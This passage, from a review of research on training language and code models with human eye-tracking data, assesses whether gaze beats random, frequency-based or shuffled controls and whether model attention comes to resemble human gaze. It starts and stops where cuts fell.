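| Sood and colleagues, paraphrasing, 100,000 examples | Untrained saliency model | 27.81 | 27.11 | 28.82 | −0.70 / 1.01 | −69% |
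| Sood and colleagues, sentence compression | Untrained saliency model | 83.4 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 0.3 / 1.6 | 19% |
| Malmaud and colleagues, mean of four models | Similarity of each word to the question | 66.5 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 6.8 / 8.2 | 83% |
| Deng and colleagues, sentiment with synthetic scanpaths | Generator never trained on eye movements | 82.9 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 84% |
| Bansal and colleagues, METEOR | Random multipliers, mean of five sets | 33.86 | 33.62 | 34.30 | −0.24 / 0.44 | −55% |
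| EyeMulator, Llama, completion | Random weights | 81.94 | 84.37 | 85.13 | 2.43 / 3.19 | 76% |
| EyeMulator, DeepSeek, translation | Random weights | 24.13 | 52.44 | 65.66 | 28.31 / 41.53 | 68% |
| EyeMulator, DeepSeek, summaries | Random weights | 22.81 | 30.22 | 33.92 | 7.41 / 11.11 | 67% |
| EyeMulator, StarCoder, translation | Random weights | 21.11 | 51.74 | 64.97 | 30.63 / 43.86 | 70% |
| EyeMulator, StarCoder, summaries | Random weights | 29.06 | 31.09 | 33.41 | 2.03 / 4.35 | 47% |

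In nine of the 12 rows, the control recovers between 40 and 84 per cent of the gain. These percentages are rough, because each is a ratio of two differences that are often small. If chance had raised Barrett and colleagues' plain score by half a point, the control's share of the gain would be 37 per cent instead of 55. An average of the percentages would also mean little, because controls such as a frequency list and an untrained network test different explanations.

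### Word frequency as a target

Barrett and colleagues ran the most careful of these controls. They trained their frequency network on the same newspaper articles and single sentences as the gaze network, but replaced each word's fixation duration with a score that is higher the rarer the word is in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English.

The share of the gain that frequency recovers varies a lot between test sets. It is 11 per cent for finding grammatical errors and 91 per cent for the larger set of abusive tweets. Gaze still has the higher F1 on all seven sets, by 0.79 points on average. Barrett and colleagues report that this advantage is significant (p < 0.01), though again they tested only one seed. The advantage comes entirely from recall, which averages 59.10 with gaze and 58.38 with frequency, while precision is slightly higher with frequency.

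The frequency and gaze networks went through the same search for settings, so extra tuning can't easily explain the remaining 0.79 points. It could explain part of the 0.96 points that the frequency network gains over the plain network, which had less to tune, and regularisation could explain another part. Barrett and colleagues didn't train a network on random targets, so we can't tell how much of the 0.96 points depended on word frequencies.

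The 0.79 points could still come from something simpler than human judgement, such as how predictable each word is, which a frequency list doesn't include. Word length is a less likely explanation here than in most studies, because Barrett and colleagues used mean fixation duration, which doesn't reflect the extra fixations that long words attract.

### Untrained copies of the gaze predictor

The untrained saliency model tests the reviewer's suspicion that Sood and colleagues' network did better only because it was larger. The full model beats the untrained version by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all three experiments, so size alone doesn't account for the gains.

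But the control results look noisy. The untrained model raises the paraphrasing score by 0.64 points with 50,000 training examples and lowers it by 0.70 with 100,000. Nothing obvious explains why the same addition should help with one amount of data and hurt with the other, so differences of this size may be chance. The full model's gain with 100,000 examples is not much larger, at 1.01 points.

Sood and colleagues also froze the saliency model after it had learned from E-Z Reader and human recordings, so that training on the task couldn't change it. This version comes closest to using predicted human gaze unchanged. It scored 25.73 and 28.26 in paraphrasing and 83.9 in compression, which is 69, 45 and 31 per cent of the full gain, respectively. In compression, the frozen model is only 0.2 points better than the untrained one, and most of the gain appears only when training on the task can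 change the saliencies learned from human gaze.

The researchers also swapped the saliency models between tasks after training. Paraphrasing with the saliencies from compression scored 23.43 with 50,000 examples, lower than with no saliencies, and 27.60 with 100,000 examples, again slightly below the plain network. Compression with the paraphrasing saliencies scored 83.8, about the same as with an untrained model. Both saliency models had started from human gaze, so whatever they learned from readers was of little use after they had adapted to another task.

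The trained saliency model had already learned to produce a number for every word in millions of sentences, and the untrained one had not. Training on any similar task, such as predicting each word's frequency, might have prepared the network equally well, and none of these versions can rule that out. Pre-training the saliency model on word frequencies and keeping the rest of the experiment unchanged would test this.

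### Random numbers as a target

McGuire and Tomuro found no gain from gaze, so there is no share to calculate. As a control, they replaced each of ZuCo's reading times with a random number between the corpus's lowest and highest values, then trained BERT to match these numbers. Accuracy was 0.85 with random gaze and 0.87 with real gaze, a difference of about one test phrase. They tested each version against the baseline and found no significant differences, but didn't test real gaze against random gaze.

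In the same comparison with recordings of brain activity, real and random data both scored 0.86. With gaze and brain data combined, the random version scored 0.87 and the real one 0.86.

The random version also shows that the penalty depends little on which words readers looked at. Before training with the penalty, the divergence between BERT's attention and human gaze was 0.44. Training on real gaze reduced it to 0.04, and training on random numbers reduced it to 0.05. The model trained on real gaze learned more about which words readers looked at longest, but this lowered its penalty only slightly. The softmax conversion had removed most of the difference between real gaze and random numbers before training began, so this experiment is a poor test of whether human gaze is useful.

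### Random weights in a code model

Random weights recover 76 per cent of the gain when EyeMulator trains Llama to complete Java code. The remaining 0.76 points amount to ten of the 1,318 test examples. Scores elsewhere in the same study vary by about as much without any change in method. For example, Llama's ordinary fine-tuning on translation with the full training data has two listed scores, 56.94 and 57.66.

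The other four rows come from the first version of the study, which used weaker baselines for DeepSeek and StarCoder. In the revised study, ordinary fine-tuning gets a METEOR score for summaries of 30.79 with DeepSeek and 31.75 with StarCoder, both higher than the random-weight scores in the table. The training setups differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that random weights mostly made up for poor fine-tuning. The full method still beats the newer baselines by 3.1 points with DeepSeek and 1.7 with StarCoder.

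Zhang and colleagues also tested versions that kept some of the human data. One dropped the gaze estimate for each class of token, and another dropped the rarity bonus and the transitions between classes. If the human parts were useful separately, these versions should beat random weights. They mostly don't:

| Model and task | Full method | Without gaze estimates | Without rarity and transitions | Random weights |
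|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, completion | 85.13 | 83.69 | 83.99 | 84.37 |
| DeepSeek, translation | 65.66 | 53.13 | 53.13 | 52.44 |
| DeepSeek, summaries | 33.92 | 30.11 | 30.22 | 30.22 |
| StarCoder, translation | 64.97 | 50.35 | 51.04 | 51.74 |
| StarCoder, summaries | 33.41 | 30.92 | 30.97 | 31.09 |

Random weights match or beat both partial versions in four of the five rows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the parts complement each other, because removing either one lowers the score. That would require an unusual interaction, in which either half of the human information alone helps no more than noise, but both halves together add 13 points in translation. More tuning for the full method, or a lucky run, would produce the same pattern.

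The control also may not separate the effect of gaze from that of rarity. The real weights combine gaze with a rarity bonus, and the study doesn't explain how the random weights were drawn. If the random ones replaced both, even the last 24 per cent of Llama's gain might come from rarity. A better control would keep the rarity bonus and shuffle the 19 gaze estimates, so that loops, for example, got the value for parameters.

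### Could a scanpath give away the answer?

*EyeTrans* is a transformer that receives programmers' gaze jumps between parts of the code. Zhang and colleagues tested changes to the network but did not run a control with altered gaze recordings. Such a control is especially important here because of how they made their training and test sets.

Zhang and colleagues needed far more examples than their 162 Java methods could provide, so they made copies of each syntax tree and shuffled the branches. A copy might have two assignments in reverse order, but every node keeps its parent, and the programmer's eye jumps stay attached to the same nodes. After removing duplicates, they had 10,676 combinations of a tree and a recording, and used 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. In the naming task, the correct answer for each copy is the original method's name.

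That makes about 66 copies of each method. The 27 students read 24 or 25 methods each, which gives roughly 660 recordings and 16 copies of each recording. If the copies were divided at random, the chance that none of a test example's 15 other copies is in the training set is 0.2 to the power of 15, or about one in 30 billion. The training set would nearly always include the same student's reading of the same method, with the correct name attached.

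This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept copies of a method together, but their scores support it. Their ordinary transformer reached an F1 of 96.90 on all readings under mild noise, although it is tiny and never receives the names in the code. A network like that could hardly name 97 per cent of methods it had never seen, especially since the right name might not occur in its training data.

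According to the published equations, the ordinary transformer doesn't represent the order of a node's children, so copies of a tree that differ only in how their branches are shuffled are the same input. For example, if a parent *a* has two children, *b* and *c*, swapping *b* and *c* makes no difference to the model. The exception is a tree with more than 200 nodes, where shuffling can change which nodes the length limit cuts off.

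In *EyeTrans*, the jumps give the network a second way to identify a recording, because each recording leaves a pattern in the embeddings that is the same in all its copies and differs from those of other recordings. The network could learn that a certain pattern belongs to a method called "sort" without learning anything about how programmers read. This would help most under the heavy noise and dropout that produced *EyeTrans*'s best-known gain.

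The description task is somewhat better protected, because Zhang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the descriptions so that the network couldn't simply memorise them. But paraphrases of one description can still end up in both the training and test sets, and the network only needs to recognise the method to produce a similar description.

If the gain comes from readers' understanding of the code, better readers should give better data. Gaze raised word overlap with the correct description by 2.0 points with the middle filter on the quality of students' summaries, and by 0.3 points with the strictest filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller training set, which is reasonable, but the result doesn't support the idea that the gain comes from human understanding.

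Three tests would separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues could give each recording a random path through the tree and keep it the same in every copy. If this worked as well as real gaze, the jumps would be helping by identifying the recording. They could also draw a new random path for each copy, so that the path no longer identified the recording, and check that the gain disappeared. The most useful test would keep each method entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Real gaze would then have to help with code that was not in the training set, which is the kind a summariser has to handle in practice.

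*EyeLayer* avoids this form of leakage because its gaze data and its summaries come from different methods. The version with gaze also has an extra module, so comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning does not isolate the contribution of human attention, although its researchers say it does. *EyeLayer* tests neither random gaze nor a version without the alignment loss. An informative control would be to shuffle the recordings among its 64 methods. The module would still learn how widely programmers usually spread their gaze, but not which parts of a given method they looked at.

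### When irrelevant cues worked just as well

The most thorough controls of this kind come from networks that answer questions about images. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a network to base its answers on the image regions people consider relevant. HINT uses maps of human attention, and SCR uses people's written explanations. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced these cues with useless ones. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so that the network learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs:

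| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The useless cues recover between 98 and 101 per cent of the gain. The differences between human, inverted and random cues are not statistically significant, and networks trained on different cues mostly get the same questions right.

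Shrestha and colleagues explain this as regularisation. The test uses a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a network that has learned to guess the usual answer does badly. Every cue lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0 per cent to between 70 and 76 per cent. The networks relied less on the usual answers, which helped on the test. On a related dataset without this difference, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. To confirm the explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the cues and added a penalty that treats every answer as wrong. Applying it to just 1 per cent of the training data gave 48.9 per cent accuracy on the first test.

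The result doesn't transfer directly to language and code. On most of the tests in the share table, a network doesn't score better by forgetting what it learned, so a regulariser that works by damaging the training fit would help less. The method does transfer, and inverted gaze would be an easy control for Barrett and colleagues' network. It would be a harsher control than random numbers because it would train the network to attend to the words that readers passed over.

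*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends the use of relevant regions, arguing that poor data has hidden the benefit. Many test questions concern objects that the network's image features don't capture, so no network could answer them by looking in the right place. Much of the training data has the same flaw. In one widely used dataset, the usual matching by location marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but matching by meaning finds only 2.6. More than half of the marked objects are therefore irrelevant, so random cues could plausibly do nearly as well.

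The same defence can be made for text. A gaze vector may average data from only four readers, contain fixations matched to the wrong token, or go through a conversion that flattens it, as McGuire and Tomuro's did. When real and random gaze perform equally well, the human signal may have been useless, or it may never have reached the network, so the result counts against gaze only if the experiment could have detected a difference.

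### The right gaze on the wrong picture

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a more recent image study, used gaze recorded during the task and included the shuffled control that *EyeTrans* lacks. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture. They gave a large model the picture, the question and the fixations, and had it write reasoning in which each step points to a location. They then trained a smaller model on these examples.

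Without gaze, the small model averaged 64.2 per cent on six tests. When the large model had to explain every fixation, the small model's average fell to 55.9 per cent. Sarch and colleagues also shuffled the fixations between pictures, so that the large model had to explain where somebody had looked in a different picture, and the average was 55.8 per cent. Making the large model explain every fixation therefore lowered the small model's accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the fixations belonged to the picture.

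The small model did better when the large model could ignore fixations and add its own locations, averaging 65.3 per cent, 1.1 points more than without gaze. Visual search improved by 3.0 points and counting by 0.7, but chart reading got 0.5 points worse. Sarch and colleagues shuffled fixations only in the strict version, so this small gain has no matching control. Shuffled fixations might do less harm here because the large model could ignore them, and they might help by prompting it to check more of the picture. After further training that rewarded correct answers and used no gaze, both versions averaged 68.8 per cent.

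### What real gaze still adds

Gaze usually beats the control. It does so in all 12 rows of the share table. To be included, a row had to show only that gaze beat the plain network, so the selection didn't guarantee that gaze would also beat the control. The rows aren't independent, because eight of them come from two studies. But gaze also beats the control on each of Barrett and colleagues' seven test sets and on all three of Bansal and colleagues' measures. Bansal and colleagues' random multipliers made the summaries slightly worse than no multipliers at all, which is evidence against the view that any numbers would do.

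Some of this consistency probably reflects which results get published, since a gaze method that did worse than random numbers would make a disappointing paper. Researchers also tend to put more work into their own method than into its controls.

Beating random numbers is also weak evidence that human gaze is needed. Random values give "the" and "dreadful" the same weight on average, and almost any sensible measure would do better than that in judging a film review. If gaze beats them, the gaze data contained something relevant, but a computer might have derived it from the text. A better test is to compare gaze with sensible numbers that need no eye-tracker. Barrett and colleagues' frequency list came within 0.79 F1 points of gaze, and RoBERTa's similarity scores came within 1.4 percentage points in Malmaud and colleagues' experiment.

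An even stronger baseline would replace real gaze data with reading times predicted by a formula from word length, frequency and predictability, and keep the training the same. For reward models, this would mean spreading the formula's values over neighbouring tokens, as Lee and colleagues do with predicted reading times.

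## Do models that use gaze come to look where people look, and does it matter?

Researchers who train networks on gaze often say that the networks learn to attend to text or code as people do. This can explain an improvement in output only if a network's attention is comparable to gaze, training brings the two closer together, and a closer match improves the output. An experiment can confirm one of these without the others. For example, McGuire and Tomuro moved BERT's attention towards human gaze, but its answers did not improve.

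### The answer depends on the measure

The simplest way to compare a transformer's attention with a reader's gaze is to average the raw attention weights over the heads, usually in the last layer. Hidden states in that layer already mix information from several words, so a 2020 method called attention flow traces the weights back through the layers to the input.

Suppose a two-layer network classifies the phrase "was dreadful" from a special token. In the top layer, that token gives a weight of 0.9 to the hidden state at "was" and 0.1 to the one at "dreadful", so "was" ranks far higher by raw attention. But in the layer below, the state at "was" took 0.8 of its content from "dreadful" and 0.2 from itself, while the state at "dreadful" drew only on itself. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. Up to 0.8 can reach "dreadful" through "was", plus 0.1 directly, for a total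 of 0.9. Only 0.2 can reach "was", so "dreadful" ranks higher by attention flow.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared both measures with the total reading times in ZuCo. The corpus includes 48 sentences that people read twice, once normally and once while looking for a particular relation, such as who worked for whom. These are the correlations with human gaze on those sentences:

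| Compared with gaze | Normal reading | Looking for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, raw attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa, raw attention | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Rarity of each word | 0.58 | 0.49 |

BERT's attention either is almost unrelated to gaze or matches it nearly as well as the two human readings match each other (0.72), depending on the measure. Raw attention generally correlated less with gaze than attention flow did, even with the best-matching head chosen for each sentence.

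The high figures are less impressive next to the last row, where word frequency alone does better than RoBERTa's attention flow. On the full set of film-review sentences, word frequency and E-Z Reader both matched gaze better than the attention flow of every transformer tested. Attention flow also correlated only weakly with gaze within a single part of speech, at 0.16 for both nouns and verbs. Much of the overall match therefore probably comes from separating content words from words like "the", and less from picking out the nouns that readers dwell on.

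Training BERT on the same task as the readers, without gaze data, hardly changed these correlations. BERT's attention flow also matched people's gaze better in normal reading than when they were looking for a relation in the text, so it doesn't seem to capture how people adapt their reading to a goal.

### What a large attention weight means

Researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a network uses. One reason is that different weights can produce the same output. In the example "The film was dreadful", the hidden states for "The" and "was" are nearly the same, so swapping their attention weights would change the weighted sum by only 0.005. The swap would clearly change how the weights compare with gaze but would barely change the classifier's output.

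Parts of a transformer other than attention also affect its answer. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points to the feed-forward layers, which process each hidden state separately after the attention step. Brandl and colleagues call the interpretation of attention an open problem and cite papers on both sides. The argument for using attention weights is that they determine how information moves between words, even if they don't determine everything that happens to it.

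Input attribution avoids the problem by ignoring the inside of the network. It removes or replaces parts of the input and records how much the output changes, which makes it the only option for closed models such as GPT-4. But deleting a word can leave a broken sentence or a program that makes no sense. Input attribution can also underrate repeated words. If a variable's name appears five times in a method, deleting one occurrence may not change the output, even if programmers look at it for a long time.

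Kou and colleagues tried 12 measures on models that write Python from a short task description. They had no eye-tracking data. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential, about 7 of the 30 in an average description, and the researchers compared these with the words each model ranked highest. The table shows F1 scores for the top five words, where five random words would score about 20:

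| How the researchers measured the model's attention | CodeGen | CodeParrot | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 9.0 | 30.3 | – |
| Attention in the last layer | 28.6 | 51.7 | – |
| Gradient of the output for each word | 40.5 | 49.2 | – |
| Deleting words (SHAP) | 30.0 | 30.2 | 31.7 |
| Replacing words with BERT's guesses | 47.1 | 46.9 | 30.0 |

CodeGen scores well below chance on one measure and far above it on another. Kou and colleagues report that GPT-4 was the model least aligned with programmers, and suggest that very large models may reason differently from people. That ranking comes from replacing words. When they deleted words instead, GPT-4 scored highest of the six models, though only by a fraction of a point.

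### Programmers' fixations and code summaries

In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) compared models' focus with programmers' real eye movements, apparently taken from the recordings used in *EyeTrans*. Six models, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama, summarised 68 of the Java methods the programmers had read.

The researchers measured each model's focus with SHAP, which masks different combinations of tokens and works out how much each one contributes to the output. For a code token *i* and a summary token *o*, SHAP gives a score v(i, o), which is positive if *i* makes *o* more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The importance of the code token is the sum of the sizes of these scores over the whole summary:

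vᵢ = Σₒ |v(i, o)|

They found no general relationship between these scores and the programmers' fixations. For any pairing of a model with a gaze measure, at most 22 per cent of the methods showed a significant correlation. These correlations averaged between −0.33 and 0.01, but individual values were often near 0.5 or −0.5, so a model relied on the code that programmers looked at in some methods and on the code they skipped in others. Values in between are missing partly because only a strong correlation is significant in a short method.

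The models agreed with one another much more than with the programmers. Their scores correlated significantly on 85 per cent of methods, with average correlations between 0.55 and 0.76, although some of this agreement may come from using SHAP on all of them. The models relied more than the programmers on comments, return values and assignments, and less on calls to other methods. Giving GPT-3.5 two human summaries as examples made its summaries more like human ones but didn't bring its focus closer to the programmers'.

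This negative result may not apply to every code task. Li and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models' attention weights overlapped with programmers' attention, one on answering questions about code and another on repairing bugs. For summarisation, however, an earlier study of attention weights in smaller models also found a poor match.

There is also little reason to expect fixations and SHAP scores to agree closely, because fixations reflect effort and SHAP scores reflect influence on the summary. A programmer may spend several seconds working out an obscure expression that contributes nothing to a one-line summary.

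### What changes after training on gaze

McGuire and Tomuro have the clearest evidence that training on gaze can make a model's attention more like a reader's. They measured how often the model and the readers attended most to the same words. They also measured the divergence between the model's attention and the readers', but this is a poor guide, because training on random numbers lowered it almost as much as training on gaze did.

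For the top *k* words, the measure is the share of words that appear on both lists, multiplied by the model's total weight on those shared words as a fraction of the human weight. The fraction can't exceed 1. If two of the top four words match and the model gives them half the weight that readers do, the score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. These are the averages on the test phrases:

| Training | Top word | Top two | Top three | Top four |
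|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Random numbers | 6.8 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 33.8 |
| Human gaze | 26.1 | 36.3 | 45.6 | 48.6 |

Human gaze raised the score for the top word by 22.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random numbers. BERT had learned something about which words hold readers' attention that carried over to phrases outside its training data. But for the top four words, random numbers account for just over half of the increase. They may raise the score by spreading attention more evenly, which gives more weight to any words that happen to match.

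Brandl and colleagues' results suggest one reason why this change in attention didn't improve accuracy. The penalty applied to raw attention in the last layer, which only weakly reflects how information travels from the input to the answer. They propose training a model's attention flow to match gaze instead. That would constrain every layer, but would also make it harder for the model to keep what it had already learned.

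EyeMulator has the opposite pattern. Its scores rose, by about three points for Llama on Java completion, while its attention stayed almost exactly where it was. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 examples per task and report these averages for "focus":

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | EyeMulator |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Java | 0.80347 | 0.80345 |
| Java to C# | 0.76240 | 0.76273 |
| Summaries | 0.73555 | 0.73555 |

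Zhang and colleagues don't define focus or compare it with human gaze, so even a large change in it would not have shown that the model's attention had become more like a programmer's gaze. The change in translation is statistically significant but only 0.04 per cent of the original value. Neither of the method's losses uses attention weights, so there was no particular reason for the weights to change.

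The model's confidence in its summaries changed much more, from −0.91 to −0.68. If these figures are average log-probabilities, as the negative values suggest, the typical probability of a token rose from 0.40 to 0.51. This is consistent with the reweighted loss simply training the model better on its task. Zhang and colleagues treat the attention figures as a diagnostic and base their argument on the task scores, but those scores can't show that the model's attention became more human.

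### Do models that match gaze give better answers?

The strongest evidence for a link comes from Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They recorded 23 people reading summaries of film plots and answering questions about them. They then took nine networks of each of three types and counted how many answered each question correctly. The last column shows how that count correlated with the distance between the networks' attention and human gaze, so a negative number means that networks did better where their attention was more human:

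| Network | Accuracy on the full question set | Correlation of success with distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN, which scans text in short windows | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet, a pre-trained transformer | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

Sood and colleagues conclude that resemblance to human gaze goes with success in the two older designs, LSTMs and CNNs, but doesn't guarantee the best performance, since XLNet was the most accurate and showed no such link. Neither part of this conclusion is very secure. They used only 32 plots, choosing 16 that most of the LSTMs and CNNs had got right and 16 that most had got wrong. Different people read the two sets, so any difference between the groups of readers could be mistaken for an effect of the networks' success. Nearly all nine XLNet networks answered nearly every question correctly, which left almost no variation in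 success for resemblance to gaze to explain.

Such a correlation also can't show that human-like attention causes right answers. When a plot states the answer plainly, both readers and networks can easily find the relevant passage. A network forced to attend to that passage might still answer incorrectly.

For code summaries, Li and colleagues had an expert rate the models' output for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. None of these ratings correlated significantly with how closely a model's focus matched programmers' fixations (the correlations were −0.13, 0.13, 0.02 and −0.07, respectively). However, the test excluded every case in which the model's focus and the programmers' fixations weren't significantly correlated. Judging by the published p-values, only about 48 of the 408 combinations of model and method remained. With so few cases, a correlation would need to reach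 nearly 0.3 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

Kou and colleagues' results include a more direct counterexample. CodeParrot had the highest agreement with programmers' keywords in the table above, at 51.7, but solved only 3.6 per cent of the programming tasks, the fewest of the six models. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent. The models differ in size and training data, so this doesn't show that human-like attention does harm, but a model can evidently pick out the right words and still fail to solve the task.

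Their analysis of errors supports this. They examined 211 wrong programs and concluded that attention could explain 57 of them, or 27 per cent. In 25 of the 57, the model had attended to the important word but misunderstood it. For example, it gave "bell" a high weight when asked for the *n*th Bell number, then wrote a program that calculated a factorial. In the other 32, or 15 per cent of all the errors, the model had overlooked something. Even this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models overlooked equally important words and still wrote a correct program.

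Brandl and colleagues tested whether the words people look at are the ones a classifier needs. They gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of a sentence one at a time, in different orders of importance, and recorded how quickly it became confident of the right answer. The best order came from small networks trained only for the task, whose importance scores correlated weakly to moderately with gaze. These networks concentrated on a few decisive words, while human gaze spreads much more evenly over a sentence. In film reviews, one of the networks often put adjectives first.

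In the search for relations, however, human gaze did better than the attention flow of all the transformers and worse only than those small networks. The people in that test knew what they were looking for, which fits Malmaud and colleagues' finding that readers who know the question spend more time on the text that answers it. For sentiment, gaze worked only as well as E-Z Reader, which does not take into account whether a review is positive.

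### Tuning a model to predict reading times

Another way to make a model more human is to change what it expects to read next. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, tuned three sizes of GPT-2 so that words the model found surprising would be the words that slowed readers down. A word's surprisal is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1/4 means 2 bits and 1/64 means 6 bits. The predicted reading time is

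time = b₀ + b₁ · surprisal + b₂ · length + b₃ · rarity

For each batch, the program calculates the values of b that best fit the recorded times, then adjusts GPT-2 to reduce the remaining error. Because length and rarity have their own terms, adjusting GPT-2 to mimic their effects would not reduce the error.

Suppose GPT-2 was trained on so many news stories that it gives a politician's surname a probability of 1/4, but readers slow down as if they had given it 1/64. Tuning the model to match reading times will lower its probability for the surname. The model will then imitate readers better but predict the text worse, because the surname was the next word.

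On most combinations of training and test corpora, the tuned models predicted reading times better. The contribution of surprisal to the fit rose by 2 to 81 per cent, though these figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best point in each training run. The models also became worse at predicting the next word and slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The text they generated tended to become more repetitive. In the large model tuned on the Dundee corpus, for example, the share of distinct words fell from 85 to 67 per cent.

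Kiegeland and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. A stronger penalty protected the model's predictions but reduced the gain in matching readers and didn't fully prevent the loss in grammar. They conclude that aligning language models with reading times isn't an effective way to improve them broadly.

The experiment doesn't prove that every kind of human-like reading makes a model worse at predicting text. Without the penalty, nothing in the training rewards good prediction, so almost any target could damage the model. But the trade-off also appears in models not tuned to gaze. Kiegeland and colleagues cite studies in which language models beyond a certain size predict reading times less well as they get better at predicting text, apparently because they predict rare names that surprise human readers. A more recent paper gives its conclusion in its title,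 *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). An n-gram model, one of the simplest kinds of language model, predicts each word from only the few words before it.

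## Which tasks, readers and model sizes does gaze help?

Most of the gaze data used in code models comes from programmers summarising short Java methods. Researchers have also used it to train models to complete unfinished programs and to translate Java into C#. But people look at different things when their task changes, as Malmaud and colleagues found when they showed readers the question in advance. Gaze recorded during summarising might therefore do little to help models write code.

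### Gaze from summaries, tested on other tasks

HumanLLM, which interrupts ordinary training every 20 batches with a batch of gaze data, nearly doubled CodeT5's BLEU score for summaries. Zhang and colleagues then tried it on the other two tasks:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | HumanLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | CodeBLEU | 5.42 | 4.77 |
| | of which syntax | 10.15 | 10.46 |
| | of which data flow | 3.40 | 1.45 |
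| Translation | CodeBLEU | 15.18 | 14.94 |
| | of which syntax | 19.38 | 18.96 |
| | of which data flow | 14.50 | 14.38 |

They conclude that fixation patterns from summarising don't transfer easily to tasks that need a different kind of attention. The evidence is weak. CodeBLEU fell by only 0.65 points in completion and 0.24 in translation, which could be chance with a single seed. The model had also barely learned either task. In the first version of the EyeMulator study, three other models scored between 52 and 72 on CodeBLEU in translation after ordinary fine-tuning.

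EyeMulator, which uses gaze statistics to set how much each token counts in the training loss, improved both tasks. These are the average gains in points over ordinary fine-tuning for the six models in the revised study by Zhang and colleagues:

| Training data | Completion (exact match) | Translation (exact match) | Summaries (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | 13.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Full training set | 15.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

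Most of the 15.8-point gain in completion comes from four models that scored over 99 per cent, which is implausibly high. The other two, Llama and Granite, gained 3.2 and 3.9 points. The gains are also about as large with the full training sets as with 200 examples, which doesn't fit the idea that gaze mainly makes up for scarce data.

EyeMulator's gaze recordings also come from summarising, so that can't explain why EyeMulator improved completion and translation when HumanLLM didn't. The training methods differ more. HumanLLM trains the model to predict gaze patterns in separate batches, which may pull its parameters away from the main task, while EyeMulator changes the weights of tokens in the task's own examples. Zhang and colleagues also chose EyeMulator's settings separately for different tasks and reported selected runs. In completion with Llama, random weights produced about three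 quarters of the gain, so that improvement may have little to do with where programmers looked. But in translation, random weights scored about 13 points below the full method with both DeepSeek and StarCoder, so the choice of weights seems to matter more there.

### Reading sessions and writing sessions

EyeMulator's corpus combines reading sessions, in which programmers saw ready-made summaries, with writing sessions, in which they wrote their own. The EyeMulator study describes the programmers as "reading and writing Java code", but what they wrote was English. It compares the two sources of gaze using Llama with the full training data:

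| Source of gaze | Completion | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.94 | 57.66 | 28.91 |
| Reading sessions | 83.84 | 60.53 | 31.43 |
| Writing sessions | 84.75 | 59.81 | 31.22 |
| Both | 85.13 | 59.33 | 30.88 |

In completion, writing sessions led by 30 points in the first version of the study but now lead by 0.91 points, or 12 of the 1,318 test examples. This supports the suspicion that a faulty training run caused the original gap.

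Zhang and colleagues suggest that gaze from writing sessions suits tasks that produce code, while gaze from reading sessions suits tasks that depend on understanding it. Their results support this only weakly. In completion, random weights scored 84.37, beating gaze from reading sessions and falling only five examples behind gaze from writing sessions. Combining the sessions gave the smallest gain in both translation and summaries, although it should make the statistics more reliable. The study's main results list 60.53 for this model in translation, which matches the score for reading sessions alone.

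The gain from gaze depended more on the type of code than on the type of session. In translation, gaze from reading sessions raised the score from 13.93 to 22.13 for methods with several control-flow statements, but only from 72.99 to 74.19 for methods that mostly handle basic values. The control-flow methods may depend more on what programmers look at, or their lower starting score may leave more room for any change in training to help.

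### Keeping only the good readers

Gaze should be more useful when it comes from people who understood the code. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filtering the data for *EyeTrans*, which feeds programmers' eye jumps into a small transformer. Two raters graded each student's summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, verbosity and English. One version kept every reading, a second dropped those with poor summaries, and a third, strict version kept only those with good ones. The exact cut-offs are unclear because the printed rule for the strict version requires the English score to be both above and below 3.

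The table gives ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, for descriptions without added noise, and F1 for choosing method names with mild noise:

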